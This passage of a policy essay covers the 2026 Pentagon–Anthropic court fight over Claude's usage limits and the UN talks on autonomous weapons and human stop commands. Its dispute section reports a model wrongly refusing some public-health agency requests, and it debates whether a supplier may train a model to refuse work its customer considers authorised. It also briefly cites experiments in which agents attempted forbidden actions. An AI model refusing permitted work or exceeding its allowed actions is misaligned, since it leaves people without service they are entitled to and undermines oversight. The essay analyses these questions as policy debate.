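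On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the Pentagon would be calling the company a danger while treating it as indispensable. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

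### Two designations and two results

The Pentagon used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. According to a brief by Anthropic (2026), the statutes are Section 3252 of Title 10 and Section 4713 of Title 41 of the US Code. Both let the government exclude suppliers whose products might expose its systems to sabotage or similar interference.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
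| Law at issue | Section 3252, and the orders of 27 February | Section 4713 |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocks the designation for the time being | 8 April: refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: largely for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Latest position | Ruling in effect in late September | Request for a rehearing pending in late November |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the statute concerns covert sabotage, not open insistence on contract terms. She noted that the day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official had written to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

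The appeals court in Washington read its statute more broadly. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority, which said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's honest, open enforcement of restrictions as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

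The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but it doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

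### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

Much of the public argument assumed that Anthropic could interrupt a military operation. In March a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, told the California court that the company might alter Claude or shut it off before or during one. In his next statement, a week later, he discussed only the risk of future updates. By the summer the government was arguing that real-time access wasn't its true concern.

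The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the technical facts undisputed. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and it can't see what users ask. A monitoring tool scores their requests for risk, but it can't intervene, and Anthropic doesn't receive the scores. The ban on autonomous warfare was "a purely contractual limit". If an officer had broken it, Anthropic wouldn't have known and couldn't have intervened at the time.

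Anthropic had some authority over how the Pentagon could use Claude, but neither the means nor the opportunity to stop a run. It had the same remedies as any contractor, such as complaining, suing or declining to supply the next version.

The company does have influence earlier, when it can train a model to refuse certain tasks. These refusals work immediately, even on a network the company can't reach. The Washington majority relied on this point. The two courts' descriptions of the technology are compatible, because a company may be unable to change a model it has already delivered but still able to make a later one refuse more. However, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use, so they could catch such a change.

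Training a model to refuse certain requests is a poor substitute for a right to halt it, because nobody at the company makes the decision at the time and the model may misjudge the request. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. A refusal at step 30 of a decision chain also doesn't undo the first 29 steps.

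### The supplier's case

A supplier may know things about a model that its customers don't. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon in January that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and didn't second-guess military expertise. Makers of other dangerous products also set limits, as when an aircraft manufacturer specifies a maximum speed without claiming authority over military operations.

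Anthropic also did not demand a general say over operations. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Judge Lin found no evidence that it had sought a role in operational decisions beyond the usage limits. According to Michael, however, the company suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call it in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. If he is right, a private company would have run a checkpoint that a crew with a minute to respond to incoming missiles could not realistically have used.

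A company also can't tell from a model's general weaknesses whether a particular strike is going wrong, especially when it can't see the prompts. Its knowledge of those weaknesses is a much stronger argument for setting limits in advance and warning customers about faults than for a remote off switch. Those limits can still matter a great deal in military use, where the other outside checks are so weak.

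### The state's case and "decision sovereignty"

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue against letting suppliers control military AI decisions. They define decision sovereignty as a state's ability to keep control over an AI-supported decision, including which model version is used, which tasks the software refuses, what the software records and who approves the final action. The state remains legally responsible for an attack, so a supplier that determines what the software will do has influence without that responsibility.

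A supplier can disrupt an army's use of a model without any hostility. It might change its terms, release a version that refuses more requests, raise its prices or withdraw. Once an army depends on one model, even the possibility of withdrawal gives the supplier bargaining power. Suppose a base relies on a hosted model to tell incoming drones from friendly aircraft, and the supplier cuts off access during an attack because it thinks the base has broken its terms. Even if the supplier is right about the terms, people could die because of the interruption.

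Thayer (2026) makes a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that sides with the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but objects to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. The rule against supplier shut-offs in President Trump's June memorandum addresses this concern for operations already under way.

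As a remedy, Wei and Shu propose making models replaceable. The state would own the software that assigns tasks, applies limits, keeps records and requests approval, and commercial models would only supply analysis to it. The army could then keep an old version of a model, return to one or switch suppliers. The Pentagon evidently lacked this flexibility in March, when it gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

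Their design would also restrict the state more than the Pentagon's current policy does. No model output could directly trigger an attack, and authorised people would have to be able to reject or interrupt it. A state that adopted the whole design would accept something close to Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare, but could later change the rule on its own.

Wei and Shu are promoting their own framework, which is still conceptual, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. Replacing a model is also harder than replacing a part with known dimensions. If an army has learned over a year that one model confuses ambulances with radar trucks in heavy rain, it has to learn the new model's weaknesses from scratch, perhaps in the middle of a war.

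## Should a weapon be allowed to attack when no human can stop it?

Under Wei and Shu's design, an authorised person could interrupt any attack. No treaty requires weapons to allow this. States have discussed in Geneva for more than a decade whether weapons that choose their own targets need a stricter rule. In September 2026 their experts agreed on a list of elements for such a rule. In November governments gave the experts two more years to turn the list into an instrument, but did not decide whether it will be binding.

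### The December 2025 draft

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. When the members agree on rules for another kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers, they add a protocol to the treaty. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) worked on a "rolling text", which its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on.

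The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. It would prohibit the use of such a weapon if its users can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. Otherwise its central demand is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure through measures such as:

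- limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out on its own
- making sure that it can't significantly change its mission parameters without a person, for instance by learning as it flies
- making sure that it "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" has a way to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself
- confining it to a defined perimeter and using it only against military objects.

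Suppose the commander in the earlier example, who had an hour to search ten kilometres of coast for radar trucks, sends a drone with four missiles and allows it two attacks. If the drone finds no radar trucks, it can't extend the search to the next bay or attack fuel lorries instead. After two attacks it must stop, even with two missiles left. The limit on attacks caps the damage from a mistake that nobody notices.

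### What "and/or" lets through

Suppose two manufacturers offer a munition that hunts radar trucks for up to nine hours. One fits a receiver that lets the operator abort the attack. The other omits the receiver to save weight and fits a self-destruct timer instead. Both munitions satisfy the December clause because it says "and/or". The clause therefore permits a weapon that nobody can reach after launch, as long as it can eventually disable itself.

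A timer and a stop command guard against different dangers. The timer keeps the munition from killing somebody a week later, as an old landmine can. It doesn't protect a bus that pulls up beside the radar truck after 20 minutes, which is the kind of danger a stop command is for. Designers could make the munition deactivate itself when it detects a bus, but that works only if it recognises the bus.

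There are good reasons for the "or", though. A radio stop command is of little use for a torpedo deep under water or a missile that flies for 12 seconds. If the clause required both features of every weapon, it would rule out some that few people object to. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions is stricter, exempting certain munitions that scatter a few target-seeking charges only if every charge has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic means of deactivating itself. Both are automatic, so even this rule doesn't give anyone a way to recall the weapon.

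### What changed by September 2026

The chair's later versions date from June, July and 3 September, according to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The experts adopted their final report on 4 September. The Japanese news article *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) summarises the final clause on stopping as a call for weapons that can be halted or neutralised "to the extent possible" (in translation).

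A state could use that phrase to argue that a small munition has no room for a receiver, so only a timer is possible. A critic could reply that the state should install a receiver if one would fit, and nobody has the job of deciding who is right.

| Subject | December 2025 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation "and/or" a way for it to disable itself | Halting or neutralising it, to the extent possible |
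| Limits on a mission | Target types, duration, area and number of attacks | Scale, target types, duration and area |
| Military objects only | Included | Gone by the July draft |
| Making or transferring weapons that can't be used lawfully | States to refrain | Deleted in September |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard | Deleted in September |

In den Bosch told delegates on 3 September that one of the paragraphs he had deleted, on making and transferring weapons, was removed because of a dispute over wording, according to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but replacing it with "should" might have weakened duties that states already have.

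Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), accuses Russia and the United States, among others, of weakening provisions that had wide support. The final version omits earlier references to design and development, and to the weapons' predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Predictability matters a good deal for a weapon that nobody can recall, because its users have nothing else to rely on after launch.

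The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can become a military objective while it carries soldiers, then stop being one an hour later, before the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to lose its military status in that time.

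The experts settled one argument about definitions. On 4 September the chair stated for the record that whether the text covers a weapon depends on what the weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. According to the UN transcript, he also explained that people choose a "specific group of targets" only if they have identified the group themselves, for example a particular formation. If they give the weapon a class of targets and it picks from that class, the weapon is autonomous. The Pentagon's directive makes about the same distinction.

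### Two more years

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ran from 16 November until early on Saturday 21 November. Governments endorsed the experts' elements and told the group to produce an instrument "without prejudging its nature". In 2028 the group must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Conference president Julien Thöni told reporters that some delegations objected to "negotiate", so the mandate uses a softer verb, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, gives the verb as "elaborate".

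日本時事新聞 compares the decision with the proposals that governments had considered:

| Proposal | Result | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Compromise in a conference document | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
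| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided nature | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The United States argued in a paper of 4 November that states could revise a non-binding document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians. The point about revision is reasonable, since weapons software changes faster than treaties do. But a government can ignore a non-binding document during a war, when the limits would matter.

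Russia takes a similar view of the law. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully covers these weapons and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control, according to the transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria replied that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve nothing. In November, delegates couldn't adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, and the Associated Press reported that advocacy groups blamed Russia for much of the obstruction.

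Most members wanted more than the mandate. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of such an instrument halfway through the conference. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and again called for binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restrict the rest. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year.

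The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a protocol in 2028. The UN General Assembly decides by majority. On 29 October its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on members of the convention to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. If the supporters left the convention and wrote their own treaty, it would bind only the states that joined. States did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997, and more than 160 joined, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left that treaty because they fear Russia, which hasn't joined it.

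Making the rules legally binding would also not, by itself, require that weapons can be recalled. If campaigners persuaded states to turn the September elements into a binding protocol but the clause on stopping stayed the same, the protocol would still allow at least some weapons that nobody can stop.

### What "meaningful human control" means

Campaigners usually call for "meaningful human control". The British group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in 2013, arguing that people must keep real influence over each use of force. It became popular partly because it is hard to argue against, but governments never agreed on what it requires. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Geneva drafters settled on "context-appropriate". According to UNODA's programme, two organisations held a side event on the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'" during the experts'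 last session.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, such as the presence of civilians. At least one person involved in its design or use must also understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for it. On this account, an operator's ability to stop the system is neither necessary nor sufficient. A munition without a communications link could qualify if it reliably broke off its attack whenever civilians appeared, while a Patriot battery might not qualify if its crew were confused about what the system could do.

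That is a demanding test for a weapon, though, because its makers would have to show that the software detects the same reasons a careful person would notice. With today's munitions, it is safer to assume that the software will miss some of them.

Some governments read the Geneva wording more loosely. Türkiye accepted the September elements on the understanding that they don't require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia calls human control important but says each state should decide what form it takes. So a government can sincerely support human control and still buy a weapon its troops can't recall.

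### Weapons that nobody can recall

Defenders of weapons that no human can stop after launch can point out that armies already have many of them. Whether those existing weapons are a fair comparison depends on what people decide before launch and how long the weapon then acts alone.

| Weapon | What people choose | Time without recall |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | The point of aim | A minute or two |
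| Javelin anti-tank missile | The vehicle that the gunner has locked on to | Seconds |
| Harop with no link | An area and a type of target (radars) | Up to nine hours |
| Captor, an American Cold War sea mine that fired a torpedo | A place and a type of target (submarines) | Months |

The shell and the Javelin are weak precedents for the Harop because so little can change before they land. The ICRC similarly contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable.

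Captor is a better precedent, because it chose its own target long after people had laid it. But civilians rarely travel through the deep sea, and a submarine is nearly always a warship. The place and the type of target therefore gave civilians much of the protection that a recall command would provide on land.

For more than a century, states have also regulated weapons that can still strike after their users no longer know what they will hit. A Hague convention of 1907 prohibits unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. It also prohibits torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing. The convention limits how long a drifting mine can stay dangerous but doesn't require that anyone be able to recall it. Its one-hour limit is stricter than the Geneva measures, which call for a limit on duration but don't give a number.

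The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people has a precedent too. It would cover weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, the same words the 1997 treaty uses to define the anti-personnel mines it bans. That treaty still allows a soldier who sees an enemy approach to detonate a similar charge by command. The charge may contain the same explosive as a banned mine, but a person looks before setting it off.

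### Can control before launch replace control during an attack?

The philosopher Nathan Wood argues that human control before launch can keep responsibility clear. A commander who chooses the weapon, area, time and type of target has made decisions that an investigator can examine. If the munition hits a bus in a place where she should have expected buses, she is responsible for sending it there, just as an artillery officer is responsible for firing a shell, and she can't shift the blame to the software.

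This is a good reply to the claim that nobody is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, but it doesn't settle whether anybody should be able to stop the weapon. Responsibility helps after a wrong attack, and may make commanders more careful beforehand, but the people on the bus needed somebody to call the munition off. The commander may also have done everything right. If the road was closed when she launched and the police reopened it half an hour later, an investigator will know that the decision was hers and find no fault with it.

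A 2026 Modern War Institute article calls a late human override the least reliable safeguard. The experience of the Patriot crews in 2003 supports this, as do the experiments in which people approved a large share of an agent's forbidden actions. An army that relied on an operator's last-second veto and neglected earlier safeguards would gain very little safety.

An operator's stop command can still be worth having, even if it is the least reliable safeguard. In an invented example, munitions with loose limits on time and area make 50 wrong attacks in 1,000 flights. An operator who stops one in five of these reduces the number to 40. Tighter limits alone reduce it to ten, and adding the operator reduces it to eight. The weakness of overrides is therefore a reason to set better limits first, but not a good reason to remove the stop command.

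The override also works in cases that the limits can't cover. If the radar truck's crew surrender after launch, or a ceasefire begins, the attack becomes wrong however carefully the area was chosen. The operator may have half an hour to react, compared with a minute for a Patriot crew. The article's objection is strongest for split-second vetoes and much weaker for a munition that still has hours to fly.

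Human control before launch can probably replace control during an attack if the flight is short, few civilians could enter the area, and the target is a military object by nature. A missile that homes in on a warship for three minutes meets those conditions. A munition that searches for lorries near a town for nine hours doesn't, so it should be used only if a human can stop it. People will disagree about cases in between, such as a 20-minute flight over farmland. Experts could narrow that disagreement with evidence on how quickly such places change, which would help more than further debate over the term "context-appropriate".

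### Would better accuracy settle the matter?

Russia and the United States both argue that autonomous weapons can reduce civilian harm. Suppose human crews attack the wrong target in 3 per cent of strikes and an autonomous munition does so in 1 per cent. Over 1,000 strikes, the munition would make 10 wrong attacks instead of 30. Anyone who still preferred human crews would have to justify the other 20.

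One answer comes from the international lawyer Yuval Shany, a former chair of the UN Human Rights Committee, who values people's capacity to do more than the rules require, even if machines comply with the rules better. George Orwell described such a case from the Spanish Civil War, when he could have shot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell let him go, partly because of the trousers, although the man was a lawful target and a weapon that followed the law of war perfectly would have fired.

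Soldiers also do less than the rules require out of fear, revenge or tiredness, which don't affect machines. Shany's argument therefore shows that counts of unlawful attacks leave out mercy like Orwell's, but not that people are better on balance. Better sensors won't settle how much weight to give that mercy, because that is a moral question.

The argument also applies much more to some weapons than to others. A gun that shoots down missiles deprives nobody of mercy. An artillery crew firing at a map reference 20 kilometres away would never have seen the people it was firing at. The loss is greatest when a person would otherwise have looked at the individual before killing him, so Shany's point supports the ICRC's ban on targeting people better than it supports a ban on every weapon without a link. The ICRC adds that the law protects wounded and surrendering soldiers, and it finds it hard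 to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon aimed at people wouldn't seriously risk attacking them.

A weapon with a lower error rate can still do more harm in total if it is used more often. If cheap autonomous munitions led an army to make 5,000 strikes instead of 1,000, a 1 per cent error rate would produce 50 wrong attacks, compared with 30 for the crews at 3 per cent. The munition could still be justified if the extra strikes shortened the war, but a government that cites the lower rate should also say how many strikes it expects.

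Accuracy is a reason to let a munition choose its target, but it doesn't justify leaving out a receiver. A munition that its operator can recall is better than an equally accurate one that she can't, unless the link to the operator itself does harm.

### Is the link a weakness?

An enemy may jam the radio link between a munition and its operator, use the signals to find either of them, or send false commands. Jamming in Ukraine has become so common that both sides fly drones on fibre-optic cables many kilometres long, and have fitted others with software that completes the attack after the radio link fails. In 2009 American officials admitted that insurgents in Iraq had been able to watch live video from Predator drones with 26-dollar software because the feed wasn't encrypted.

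Some of these problems are smaller for a link that only carries a stop command. The munition can receive without transmitting, so it doesn't give away its position. It can reject any command without the right cryptographic signature. And if its software accepts only "stop", an enemy who forged the signature could stop the munition but couldn't redirect it against the troops who launched it. But the operator can't see what the munition's sensors detect. She would have to learn about the bus from another drone or from somebody on the ground, and sometimes she would learn too late.

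Jamming is harder to deal with because the designers must decide what the munition does when it receives no signal. Suppose an enemy jams 30 munitions, each with an hour left to fly, and the chance that civilians arrive at a given target and stay there is 2 per cent in any ten minutes, as in the earlier example. If the munitions continue for the full hour, about three of them will face a target that has become unlawful to attack, and nobody will be able to recall them. If they all break off at once, the enemy has defeated 30 munitions with a jammer. If they continue for ten minutes and then break off, the expected number facing an unlawful target drops below one, and those already close to their targets can still strike.

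The military objection to a link is therefore an objection to a rule that every munition must abort the moment it loses contact. A stop command that jamming can block is still useful on the many days without jamming, and it hinders the attacker little if the munition may finish a short, tightly limited mission without contact. An army that can't manage even a receiver and a ten-minute limit has to rely wholly on what it knew at launch.

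The ten-minute limit can vary by location. Over open sea, a commander might let a munition hunt warships for the rest of its hour after losing contact. Near a market, she might allow it no time, provided it has somewhere empty to come down.
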